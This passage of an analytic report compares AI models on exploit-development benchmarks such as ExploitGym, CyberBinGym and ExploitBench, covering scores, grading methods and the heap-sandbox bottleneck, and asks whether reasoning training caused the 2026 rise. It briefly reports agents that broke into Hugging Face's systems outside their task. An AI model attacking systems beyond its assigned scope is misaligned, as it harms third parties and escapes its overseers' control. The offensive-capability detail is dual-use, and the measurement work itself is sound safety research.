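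OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that the agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July were running ExploitGym, so some flags in such runs might come from attacks on systems outside the task. In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reported that the company now used its own version of the benchmark, with stronger isolation and strict monitoring for misbehaviour. On that version, the new GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol and GPT-5.5-Cyber.

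OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September, reports the highest score so far, 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra. It also lists three Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5.1 (30.4%), Fable 5 (28.4%) and Opus 5 (22.0%). According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, the Claude scores for this benchmark don't come from the publicly available Fable 5.1. The similar scores of Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore not good evidence that the two models are equally skilled.

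Comparing only scores from the same report avoids most of these problems. GPT-5.5 solved 2.2 times as many tasks as GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol 1.6 times as many as GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 Astra 1.4 times as many as Sol. Multiplying these ratios gives about a fivefold increase between March and September 2026. Dividing Astra's score by GPT-5.4's would give a sevenfold increase, but part of that comes from the changes in conditions. The ratios shrink with each generation while the gains in percentage points grow, from 7 to 10 to 12, so the series alone doesn't show whether progress is slowing.

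If Astra's score uses the original 898 tasks and counts only intended bugs, Astra solved 381 tasks. At least 381 of the bugs would then be exploitable, and Mythos Preview's 157 solves would cover at most 41% of the exploitable bugs. Some of Astra's increase could also come from public information about the bugs. OpenAI raised this concern and tested the model on newer vulnerabilities, but not with ExploitGym.

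A high ExploitGym score also doesn't mean a model can take over a complete browser. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol found bugs and built exploitation primitives in Firefox and Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, but did not produce a full working exploit on its own.

### CyberBinGym: working without the source code

Many security updates reach users only as compiled programs. In *CYBERBINGYM*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can work out which bug such an update fixed and use that bug to attack the previous version. The benchmark's 100 tasks come from 53 widely used open-source projects. The agent receives the compiled program from before and after the fix, with function and variable names removed. It gets no source code, bug description or input that triggers the bug. Half of the programs have more than about 2,800 functions, so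 even finding the change takes work.

Wijayadi and colleagues score two results separately. An agent recovers the vulnerability if it produces an input that triggers the expected failure in the old version of the program but not in the new one. It completes an exploit if it retrieves a secret flag from a running copy of the old version. Researchers then read the log to confirm that the flag came from a real exploit. Unlike ExploitGym, their benchmark also credits exploits that use a different bug. The budget was about 1,000 model calls per task, and the safeguards were off.

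| Agent and model | Recovered the bug | Exploited the program | Gap | Average cost per task | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 | 88% | 20% | 68 points | $28.11 | 2.1 hours |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 85% | 6% | 79 points | $14.90 | 1.3 hours |
| Kimi Code, Kimi K3 | 64% | 0% | 64 points | $38.34 | 5.8 hours |

Including failed attempts, GPT-5.6 cost about $140 per exploit and Opus 5 about $250. Kimi K3 cost the most per task and produced none.

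Unexploitable bugs explain at most part of the gap between recovery and exploitation. At least 22 of the programs are exploitable, because at least one model exploited each of them. Of those 22, Opus 5 got no further than a crash in 13, Kimi K3 in 17, and GPT-5.6 in only two. GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 recovered almost the same number of bugs, but GPT-5.6 exploited 16 programs that Opus 5 did not, and Opus 5 exploited only two that GPT-5.6 did not. A split that uneven would occur by chance about once in 800 times. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview showed the same pattern in Anthropic's Windows test.

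Describing the bug to the agents made little difference. On 50 tasks, a description raised Kimi K3's recovery rate from 64% to 70% and led to its only exploit. GPT-5.6 produced 12 exploits without the description and 10 with it, a difference well within chance. In failed attempts, the agents often reproduced a crash without gaining useful control of memory, or kept pursuing an idea that could not work on the target.

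The patched program appears to be more useful. On 20 tasks, GPT-5.6 recovered 11 bugs without it and 18 with it. Exploits rose from two to five, which could easily be chance. Wijayadi and colleagues also checked the logs of all 26 successful exploits for the patch's influence. In 17, a difference between the two versions led the agent directly to the bug it exploited. In another seven, the patch influenced the agent's search less directly. In four of those seven, GPT-5.6 judged the patched bug too weak to be useful and searched for a better one.

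GPT-5.6's results varied by type of bug, although the categories don't separate the heap from the stack. The model recovered 37 of the 40 bugs that let a program read or write past the end of a block of memory, but exploited only four of those programs. It did better on bugs involving memory the program had already released, exploiting six of 20, and best on invalid pointers, exploiting eight of 15. It also succeeded more often on high-complexity tasks (27.5%) than on low- and medium-complexity ones (15%). Wijayadi and colleagues suggest that a larger program may offer more ways to gain control once an agent has found a crash, but the groups are too small to confirm this.

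Wijayadi and colleagues then took the 20 programs that GPT-5.6 had exploited and rebuilt them with stack canaries, address randomization and other standard protections. The model still recovered 15 of the bugs but exploited only two of the programs. The researchers caution that part of this drop came from ordinary variation between attempts and some technical failures.

Their repeated runs indicate how large that variation is. In another set-up of 20 tasks, GPT-5.6 tried each task three times, with success rates of 11.7% for one attempt, 20% for two and 25% for three. These rates mean that the model solved three tasks once, two tasks twice and none all three times. When one attempt at a task succeeded, another attempt at the same task succeeded in only 4 of 14 cases, or 29%. At that rate, the model would have repeated about six of the 20 exploits in a second run with no added protection.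 The sample is small, but it suggests that much of the fall from 20 to two came from choosing tasks that the model had already solved once. ExploitGym chose the tasks for its defended runs in the same way.

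## ExploitBench: how many exploitation steps each model completes

Lee and Brumley published ExploitBench in May 2026. It contains only 41 bugs, all in V8, but it grades a model's progress on each bug across 16 steps.

### The bugs and the automatic checks

All 41 bugs are public and patched. For each one, the model receives V8's source code, a short description of the bug, the patch, and compiled versions from before and after the fix, but no input that triggers the bug. It gets three attempts of 300 turns each. The target is V8's standalone shell, with the engine's standard defences on, including the heap sandbox. Running code in the shell is like controlling one browser tab, where an attacker would still have to escape the browser's process sandbox.

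Lee and Brumley say on the project's website that they chose the bugs from the V8 team's list of flaws that people had already exploited in contests, for Google's rewards or in real attacks. A perfect score should therefore be possible, whereas an unknown share of ExploitGym's bugs may be unexploitable. This difference probably helps explain why Mythos Preview succeeded much more often on ExploitBench than on ExploitGym's V8 bugs.

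| Tier | Steps | What the model has to do | How the grader checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 2 | run the code that the patch changed | records which lines ran |
| Triggering | 3 | cause a crash or other fault that the patch prevents | compares the vulnerable and patched versions |
| Engine primitives | 4 | gain control of objects and memory inside the heap sandbox | random challenges |
| General primitives | 5 | find hidden addresses, and read and write memory outside the sandbox | random challenges |
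| Full control | 2 | hijack control flow and run code | random challenges |

The grader uses random challenges, so no human or language model has to judge the results. To earn credit for reading memory, for example, the submitted code must fetch a random value. To test a control-flow hijack, the grader picks a random address and checks whether the program tried to run instructions from that address. To earn credit for code execution, the submission must make the program perform an operation that JavaScript cannot request, using a label the grader has just generated. The grader repeats each test three times with new secrets and a new memory layout, and gives credit only if the code passes every time.

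Lee and Brumley audited 615 of the 1,107 attempts in their main set-up and found 429 submissions that contained a fixed address, none of which earned credit. The checks are less strict about which bug a model uses. Lee and Brumley describe comparing results with the patched version only for the triggering tier, so primitives built from another flaw in the same old version of V8 might also earn credit. Models often switched bugs this way in ExploitGym.

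The published accounts disagree about who ran the tests. The ExploitBench paper states that Anthropic had no part in the measurements. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) states that Anthropic ran all the Claude models and sent the results to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. The project's website supports Anthropic's account and adds that Lee and Brumley had no access to Mythos Preview. Who ran the tests matters less with automatic grading than it would with a human or model judge, because Lee and Brumley could run the returned exploits through the grader themselves.

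### Where each model stops

In the main setup, every model used the same simple scaffold. A bug counts toward a model's result for a tier if the model completed at least one of that tier's steps in any of its three attempts.

| Model | Coverage | Triggering | Engine primitives | General primitives | Code execution | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
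| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | $35 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1 |

Coverage is a weak sign of skill because the patch shows the model where to look. Dividing each count by the one before it gives a conversion rate for each later step.

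| Model | Coverage to triggering | Triggering to engine primitives | Engine to general primitives | General primitives to code execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 90% | 95% | 60% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66% | 48% | 15% | 0 of 2 |
| Opus 4.7 | 59% | 50% | 0 of 12 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58% | 70% | 0 of 16 | – |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 51% | 48% | 0 of 10 | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39% | 0 of 16 | – | – |
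| GLM 5.1 | 34% | 23% | 0 of 3 | – |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 15% | 0 of 6 | – | – |
| Haiku 4.5 | 13% | 0 of 5 | – | – |

Haiku 4.5 and MiniMax M2.7 mostly failed at triggering the bugs. Kimi K2.6 triggered 16 bugs but built no primitives from them. Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each built engine primitives on 10 to 16 bugs but never got past the heap sandbox. GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox on two bugs and hijacked control flow on one of those, but did not run code.

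Opus 4.7 got past the sandbox in 0 of 12 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 24%, so a zero doesn't prove that a model can't do it. But GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro together turned engine primitives into general ones in 2 of 51 cases (4%), compared with 60% for Mythos Preview.

The conversion rates are approximate because a model can earn credit for a primitive without submitting a crash. The leaderboard's counts suggest that Gemini 3.1 Pro did this on three bugs. If so, it built primitives on 13 of the 23 bugs it triggered, or 57%, and was only slightly ahead of Opus 4.7 at that step.

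The eight publicly available models did best on bugs in which V8 confuses one type of data with another while running WebAssembly, a compact format for compiled code in browsers. Lee and Brumley note that these bugs involve little code and that the path from bug to primitive is short and well documented. The same models built no primitives from bugs in the compiler that turns JavaScript into machine code as a page runs. Those bugs often produce wrong code without a crash, and a model has to work out how several stages of the compiler interact.

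Mythos Preview's 18 successes were six of the WebAssembly bugs, three compiler bugs and nine from a historical group that Lee and Brumley do not sort by type. They conclude that the type of bug makes little difference for a model this strong, but three compiler bugs are weak evidence for that.

### The sandbox and Mythos Preview

Lee and Brumley say that Mythos Preview meets no boundary between a crash and code execution, and they report a conversion rate from engine to general primitives of "essentially 1". However, they calculate this rate only over the 21 bugs on which the model had already built a general primitive, which makes a result near 1 almost inevitable. Over all 35 bugs on which it built an engine primitive, the rate is 60% (95% Wilson interval of about 44% to 74%).

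Mythos Preview failed most often at the heap sandbox, where it stopped on 14 bugs, compared with four at triggering, two at engine primitives and three between general primitives and code execution. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also stopped at the sandbox, but Mythos Preview got past it more often.

The leaderboard lists Mythos Preview as getting past the sandbox on 22 bugs instead of 21, probably because the model ran code on one bug without submitting a general primitive for credit. Counting that bug raises the conversion rate to 63%.

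The 300-turn limit may have caused some of the 14 failures. Lee and Brumley argue that it did not constrain the other eight models, whose failed attempts ended with widely varying numbers of turns left. But Mythos Preview needed an average of 206 turns to reach its first general primitive, with a standard deviation of 67. That average excludes any attempt that would have needed more than 300 turns, and the spread suggests that there were some.

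These figures also conflict with the paper's statement that each step takes roughly ten times as many turns as the last. Mythos Preview reached its first engine primitive after 139 turns on average, so the next tier took only about 50% more. At that rate, a larger budget could help quite a lot, whereas it would help very little if each step took ten times as many turns.

Running Mythos Preview in the main set-up cost about $25,000, or about $1,400 per exploited bug, including failed attempts. The leaderboard's prices for this model are estimates. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of such a bug against the version of V8 in use.

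### How often an attempt succeeds

Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18 bugs, with a median of two successes in three attempts per bug. Between 28 and 44 of its 123 attempts therefore succeeded, a single-attempt solve rate of 23% to 36%, compared with a best-of-three rate of 44%.

Mythos Preview is much more reliable inside the sandbox than outside it. On the 35 bugs where it built an engine primitive at least once, it did so in 99 of 105 attempts (94%). On the 21 bugs where it built a general primitive at least once, it did so in 41 of 63 attempts (65%). Both rates exclude the bugs on which it never succeeded, so they overstate its overall reliability. Of the 99 attempts that built an engine primitive, 41 went on to build a general one. The conversion rate at the sandbox is therefore 41% when counted by attempt, compared with 60% when counted by bug (21 of 35).

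The other models were less consistent even at building engine primitives. Counting only bugs where a model built one at least once, GPT-5.5 did so in 79% of attempts, Sonnet 4.6 in 70% and Opus 4.7 in 67%. GPT-5.5 built an engine primitive in 31 attempts and got past the sandbox in two of them, or 6%.

A model that rarely produces an exploit can still produce a reliable one. The grader's three-round rule excludes exploits that work only by luck on one memory layout. Cheng and colleagues describe one case in which Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that worked almost every time, while the publicly known exploits for the same bug worked only some of the time. Lee had privately discussed the same technique with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. No public information about the technique existed, so the model is unlikely to have copied it. This is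 only one case, and ExploitBench does not test whether exploits still work when the attacker is unsure which version of V8 the target runs.

### Coaching and vendor tools

Lee and Brumley repeated the whole test with coaching, the automatic prompts that helped GPT-5.5 and held back Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Mythos Preview, the number of bugs with a general primitive rose from 21 to 27, but the number with code execution fell from 18 to 16. The leaderboard's results for each bug show that, with coaching, the model got past the sandbox on eight bugs where it had previously failed and failed on one where it had succeeded. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. For code execution, it gained three bugs and lost five, which is no evidence of an effect. Coaching also raised the cost per attempt from $204 to $299, so some of the gain at the sandbox may come from longer attempts.

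ExploitBench also tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's agent software, which shares its name with the company's 2021 code generator. The leaderboard includes Codex with coaching, a combination that is not in the paper.

| GPT-5.5 set-up | Engine primitives or further | Past the sandbox | Code execution | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple scaffold | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Simple scaffold, coaching | 22 | 1 | 0 | $67 |
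| Codex | 20 | 1 | 1 | $10 |
| Codex, coaching | 32 | 10 | 2 | $25 |

Lee and Brumley call the benefit of vendor tools real but small. This is true for code execution, which GPT-5.5 achieved on two bugs with its best set-up, compared with 18 for Mythos Preview. The benefit was larger at the sandbox step. With Codex and coaching together, GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox on ten bugs, which included every bug where it had done so with the simple scaffold and eight more. If the two set-ups were equally effective, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The improvement closed 40% of the gap to Mythos Preview at that step, at half the cost of the simple scaffold. A ranking based only on the simple scaffold therefore understates how close GPT-5.5 was to general primitives.

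Coaching also explains why Mythos Preview has two headline scores, 18 and 21. The model ran code on 18 bugs without coaching and 16 with it, including 13 bugs in both set-ups. Cheng and colleagues confirm that the figure of 21 combines the two. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* reports that the model reached the highest tier on 21 bugs with occasional human hints, but the coaching prompts are automatic. Because 21 is a best-of-six result, 18 is the figure to compare with the other models in the main table.

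### Scores after May 2026

Lee and Brumley tested all nine models in one season, so their results compare models rather than testing dates. Later scores come from other testers. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists Anthropic's reported score for Claude Fable 5. OpenAI published scores for three more models when it launched GPT-6 Astra.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Score | Reported by |
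|---|---|---|---|
| May | GPT-5.5 | 29% | Lee and Brumley |
| May | Mythos Preview | 68% | Lee and Brumley |
| June | Claude Fable 5 | 78.0% | LLM Stats |
| September | Claude Opus 5 | 70% | OpenAI |
| September | GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | OpenAI |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 100% | OpenAI |

These percentages may not measure the same thing. The 68% for Mythos Preview appears to be the share of steps across all bugs that the model completed in at least one of three attempts. The leaderboard also lists the model's average per attempt, which is 9.55 of 16 steps, or 60%. Epoch AI describes its chart as showing the average, but the data comes from the same leaderboard, so the chart is not an independent measurement.

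OpenAI does not say which measure it used. GPT-5.6 Sol's 78.5% can't be a simple share of the 41 bugs, since 32 bugs would be 78.0% and 33 would be 80.5%. Claude Fable 5's 78.0% could be 32 bugs, and LLM Stats describes the score as the share of challenges in which a model captures the target. But the site's label, "Cap%", resembles the leaderboard's name for the share of steps. Fable 5 was far ahead of Mythos Preview, which fully exploited 18 bugs, if it fully exploited 32, but its lead was much smaller if it completed 78% of the steps.

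Test conditions can also differ, so the same model could easily get different scores in OpenAI's results and in Generality Labs' repackaged version of Lee and Brumley's benchmark. OpenAI reports each model's best result at any reasoning setting. Generality Labs' version defaults to one attempt per bug and counts an attempt that wasn't successfully graded, such as a refusal, as an error instead of a low score.

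GPT-6 Astra's 100% is easier to interpret, because a perfect score means the model ran code on all 41 bugs, whether the score counts bugs or steps. The best result in May was 18, or 21 with six attempts. OpenAI's own GPT-5.5 managed two, with coaching and Codex. Differences in conditions could explain part of the increase but hardly most of it, because coaching and tools added little to code execution in May.

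Published solutions could account for another part. Lee and Brumley have no set of unpublished bugs, but OpenAI built a newer version of the benchmark using 20 serious V8 bugs from June to August 2026. On these, GPT-6 Astra's code-execution rate was 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol's was 5.5%. OpenAI attributes Sol's low score to the 300-turn limit and reports 11.5% for runs that hit fewer limits. One attempt at each of 20 bugs could not produce a rate of 5.5%, so these figures must be averages over repeated attempts. Astra's average of 39.0% means it exploited at least eight of the 20 bugs at least once.

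Astra's fall from 100% to 39.0% doesn't measure how much it had relied on published solutions, because the two tests also differ in other ways. People had exploited all 41 of the original bugs, but OpenAI warns that some of the 20 new ones may not allow code execution. The new test also includes official releases of Chrome as well as V8 alone. The comparison between the two OpenAI models is better evidence of progress, because both faced the same recent bugs. Astra's rate was more than three times Sol's, even using the higher figure for Sol.

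ExploitBench scores therefore increased greatly between May and September 2026, but they can't be used to calculate a rate of progress. The scores between those dates may use different measures, and the original 41 bugs can no longer show any improvement over Astra. The newer set could still show improvement, but OpenAI built it for internal use and has published scores only for Astra and Sol.

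## Whether reasoning training brought a jump

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning-trained model. These models learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before they answer. Other developers soon released similar models. Solve rates rose steeply over the next two years, and AISI dates its current trend in cyber capabilities from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. The timing alone doesn't show that reasoning training caused the rise, because developers also made many other changes in the same period.

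To isolate the effect of reasoning training, a developer could take two copies of one base model, train only one to reason, and give both the same challenges with the same scaffold and budget. No developer appears to have published such a test for binary exploitation. A simpler test would run one model with thinking on and off, but this would measure only the effect of thinking during the challenges, because a model with thinking off keeps whatever else it learned in reasoning training. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, can run either way, but Anthropic does not compare the two settings in its exploitation scores.

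### Fourteen bugs in one web server

*AI Cyber Risk Benchmark* (Ristea, Mavroudis and Hicks, October 2024) is the closest to a controlled comparison. It tested six models on the same 14 bugs in a modified copy of the web server Nginx. The organisers of a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, had planted the bugs and published them only recently, so the models had probably not seen them. All 14 are memory errors, ten of them involving the heap, so the results cover only memory corruption.

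Each model received the vulnerable code, the test program that would run its input, and the type of memory error to cause. It had up to eight tries to write an input that caused the error. After a failure it saw the program's output and criticised its own attempt, but it had no debugger or command line.

| Model | Reasoning-trained | All bugs (14) | Heap bugs (10) | Tries used | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
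| o1-preview | yes | 11 | 7 | 46 | $31 |
| o1-mini | yes | 2 | 1 | 105 | $16 |
| GPT-4o | no | 3 | 2 | 93 | $75 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | no | 3 | 3 | 92 | $6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | no | 3 | 2 | 98 | $14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | no | 2 | 2 | 99 | $15 |

Ristea and colleagues report a 64.71% success rate for o1-preview, but they divide by 17 bugs, three of which are missing from the published project. The rate is 79% over the 14 bugs that are present.

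o1-preview triggered every bug that any other model triggered, plus five more. It triggered eight bugs that GPT-4o missed and missed none that GPT-4o triggered, a split that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. A larger budget is an unlikely explanation. o1-preview took about five times as long over each first answer, but GPT-4o used twice as many tries and cost more than twice as much. All of GPT-4o's successes came within three tries, so a few more tries would probably not have closed the gap.

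But o1-mini also had reasoning training and triggered only two bugs, so reasoning training was not enough by itself, even in this favourable setting. o1-preview's larger size may have mattered too. The test stops at the crash, so it doesn't measure whether a model can build exploit primitives.

The Nginx test may have suited o1-preview especially well, because it required good code analysis but hardly any tool use, while developing an exploit requires a great deal of both. The first version of OpenAI's *o1 System Card*, from September 2024, includes results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. METR found that o1-preview and o1-mini were better than public models at planning and at writing code in one step, but struggled to use tools and respond to feedback. On METR's general agent tasks, o1-preview did worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple scaffold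 and matched it only after METR adapted the scaffold.

### OpenAI's CTF scores

OpenAI tested its models on CTF challenges before and after it introduced reasoning training, and reported the results by difficulty. It tested GPT-4o on 172 tasks in four categories. The later tests used more than a hundred tasks in five categories, and the o1 and o3-mini tests allowed up to 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. Each score in the table is the share of challenges the model solved within the stated number of attempts.

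| Date of report | Model | High school | Collegiate | Professional | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 19% | 0% | 1% | 10 |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | 43% | 0% | 7.3% | 12 |
| December 2024 | o1-preview, new method | 50% | 25% | 16% | 12 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 46% | 13% | 13% | 12 |
| January 2025 | o3-mini | 61% | 21% | 21% | 12 |
| April 2025 | o4-mini | 80% | 55% | 41% | 12 |
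| April 2025 | o3 | 89% | 68% | 59% | 12 |

Every test includes binary exploitation, but OpenAI does not report a separate score for it, so the series can show a jump in general CTF skill but cannot show whether binary exploitation in particular improved as sharply.

The professional score rose from 1% for GPT-4o to 7.3% for o1-preview, while the collegiate score stayed at zero. OpenAI noted that most of the solutions from o1-preview and o1-mini were shortcuts that the contest organisers had not foreseen. Three months later, the December version of OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) gave o1-preview 25% on collegiate challenges and 16% on professional ones, after an update to the evaluation method. The new method raised o1-preview's professional score by 8.7 points, more than the 6.3-point gain from GPT-4o to o1-preview. Comparing GPT-4o's original score with o1-preview's revised one would therefore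 greatly overstate the effect of reasoning training.

The full o1 model scored no higher than o1-preview. OpenAI attributed this largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following, which suggests that skills other than reasoning limited the scores. In January 2025, OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* reported a modest improvement on a set in which OpenAI had repaired fewer than 10% of the challenges.

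The largest gain came between two generations of reasoning-trained models. On professional challenges, o1 solved 13% and o3 solved 59%. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* attributes the improvement to better tool use and the ability to use long attempts. Model size explains little of the gain, because the small o4-mini solved about twice as many professional challenges as the small o3-mini. OpenAI also changed its procedure slightly, running 16 attempts per challenge and calculating the 12-attempt score from the best set. That probably helped o3 a little but could hardly account for a 46-point gain.

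Exposure to published solutions may have contributed more. OpenAI excluded runs with web browsing from these scores, but all the challenges were public, so the models' training data could have included solutions.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025. XBOW (2025), which sells automated penetration testing, quotes OpenAI as finding that GPT-5 performed about as well on CTFs as an earlier OpenAI model. XBOW reports that GPT-5 did more than twice as well inside its own platform. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, but it is consistent with results on InterCode-CTF, where a better scaffold tripled GPT-4o's score. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it ran only the professional challenges, and the model saturated them.

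Anthropic's pwn scores begin in February 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could already reason at length. There is no earlier score for comparison, so Anthropic's scores can't make up for OpenAI's missing breakdown.

### AISI's curves under a fixed token cap

AISI has tested models released since November 2022 on its own CTF suite. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* charts their scores on the two easier levels, technical non-expert and apprentice. Every model could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The scores are averages over ten attempts for models up to Claude Opus 4 and five from GPT-5 onwards.

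Because the token cap was fixed, a larger allowance cannot explain the rise, but models differ in how much of the allowance they can use. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that in AISI's simulated attack on a company network, GPT-4o's progress flattened early, while the newest models were still advancing steeply past a million tokens. If the same is true of the CTF suite, part of the rise comes from newer models using tokens that older ones could not use productively.

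Success on AISI's harder levels has risen sharply, but AISI gives no baseline from before reasoning training. It reports that no model completed an expert-level task before April 2025 and that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Its chart for the harder levels starts with models from August 2025, when reasoning-trained models were already common, and uses a cap of 50 million tokens. AISI does not report binary exploitation separately from other skills at any level.

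AISI's suite also doesn't capture most of the change in exploit development in 2026. The Decoder reads Mythos Preview's scores on the easier levels as roughly 95% and 85%, in the same group as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which leaves little room for improvement on those levels.

The expert tasks are too few to separate the best models clearly. OpenAI published AISI's results for GPT-5.5, which solved 90.5% of the expert tasks in at least one of five attempts, against 71.4% for GPT-5.4. These percentages match 19 and 15 tasks out of 21. If GPT-5.5 solved every task GPT-5.4 did plus four more, the gap could still be chance, because two equally capable models that differed on four tasks would split them this unevenly one time in eight.

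### The rise in working exploits in 2026

The second possible jump is the rise in complete exploits against real software in spring 2026. Reasoning training alone can't explain it, because Opus 4.6 had reasoning training and, Carlini and colleagues report, generally had a near-0% success rate at developing exploits on its own. Mythos Preview then succeeded in most of its Firefox attempts.

GPT-5.5 saturated OpenAI's professional CTFs, but it did not independently produce a complete exploit in VulnLMP, an internal evaluation in which the model searches for flaws in widely used, well-defended software, including browsers. It kept up research for several days at a time, found credible memory errors, and in some cases built controlled primitives. OpenAI identified the main bottleneck as "exploit development judgment", which meant choosing which leads deserved more work, turning crashes into controlled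 primitives, and discarding bugs that could only cause a crash.

Epoch AI notes that some observers doubt Mythos Preview was a leap, because GPT-5.5 matches it on a range of cyber benchmarks. But many of those benchmarks were close to saturation, and ExploitBench clearly separated the two models.

Results from Anthropic's later models are a better reason for caution about the word "jump". On the Firefox 147 benchmark, Opus 4.6 produced complete exploits in about 1% of attempts at most. Anthropic reports 8.8% for Opus 4.8 and 52.4% for Opus 5. The Opus line therefore made much of the same gain over several releases between February and July 2026. Mythos Preview arrived in April, ahead of the Opus models, which made the change look more sudden.

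An exploit has several stages, so moderate improvements at each stage can also produce a steep rise in finished exploits, without any single new ability or training method.

### Budget, scaffold, size and practice

In ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview made about the same number of calls per task, so larger budgets explain little of the difference between them. Extra time helped Mythos Preview but not Opus 4.6. The ability to keep making progress is a property of the model, and a developer can train it.

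Better scaffolds probably explain much of the rise in CTF scores, since the same models scored differently when the method and tools changed. They explain much less of the rise in working exploits, because coaching and vendor tools did little to help models achieve code execution in ExploitBench.

Model size has some effect in nearly every comparison. o1-preview beat o1-mini on the Nginx bugs, and o3 beat o4-mini on CTFs. But in ExploitGym, GPT-5.6 Terra scored almost as high as the larger GPT-5.6 Sol, so a larger model does not always score much higher. Mythos Preview may well be larger than Opus 4.6, but their sizes are unpublished, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the difference between them is due to size.

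Longer training on agentic tasks, in which a model practises using tools over many steps, fits the evidence best. It would explain o1-preview's weak tool use, the large gain with o3, and the growing benefit that newer models get from long attempts. GPT-5.5 also passed 14 of 15 simulated-network scenarios, up from 11 for GPT-5.4, and OpenAI attributes its results to persistence at exploitation. One scenario involves binary exploitation, but GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex had already passed it. The evidence for this explanation is mostly developers' accounts of their own results, because none has published scores for a model with and without agentic training.

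The effects of agentic training and reasoning training are also hard to separate. Developers can use reinforcement learning for both, and a model that reasons between actions may learn more from long tasks. Reasoning training could have been necessary for the exploits of 2026 even though it was not sufficient. The published scores can't show whether it was necessary, because they include no recent frontier model without reasoning training.

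Direct training on security work is another possible cause. GPT-5.5-Cyber outscored GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym, but OpenAI had also trained it to refuse less often, which may explain some of the difference. Z.ai trained GLM 5.3 to find vulnerabilities, and the model repeatedly broke into Firefox. But it rarely achieved a complete hijack in Anthropic's internal test, so such training does not guarantee broad skill at exploitation.

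### Opus 5, Mythos 5 and training on cyber tasks

In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to exploit software. They described the skill as a consequence of general improvements in "code, reasoning, and autonomy". In July, Anthropic said that it had not deliberately trained Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and that any skill the model had in this area probably came from general gains. Anthropic published Opus 5's scores next to those of Opus 4.8, an earlier model in the same line, and Mythos 5, a stronger model that it withholds from general release.

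| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete hijacks | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: at least register control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox 147: code execution | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: share of steps, with coaching | 40% | 70% | 78% |
| ExploitBench: code executions in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |

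The OSS-Fuzz test is smaller than the one Anthropic used in April. It covers about 830 entry points in 228 projects, all with known crashing inputs, but the model receives no clues about the bugs. The ExploitBench percentages are shares of steps completed, averaged over the bugs. The 70% that OpenAI listed for Opus 5 is probably also such an average, rather than the share of bugs on which the model ran code.

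Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but substantially worse at exploiting them. The OSS-Fuzz results directly support the claim about finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic also cites the Firefox results for this claim, but they don't support it directly, because the model receives the crashes at the start and register control is already a step in exploitation.

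On the Firefox benchmark, Opus 4.8 went on to run code in 13% of its attempts that reached at least register control, compared with 60% for Opus 5 and 98% for Mythos 5. Opus 5 reached register control nearly as often as Mythos 5, so most of the gap between them came from the later step. The exact rates may depend on a few bugs, since two bugs accounted for almost all of Mythos Preview's exploits on this benchmark.

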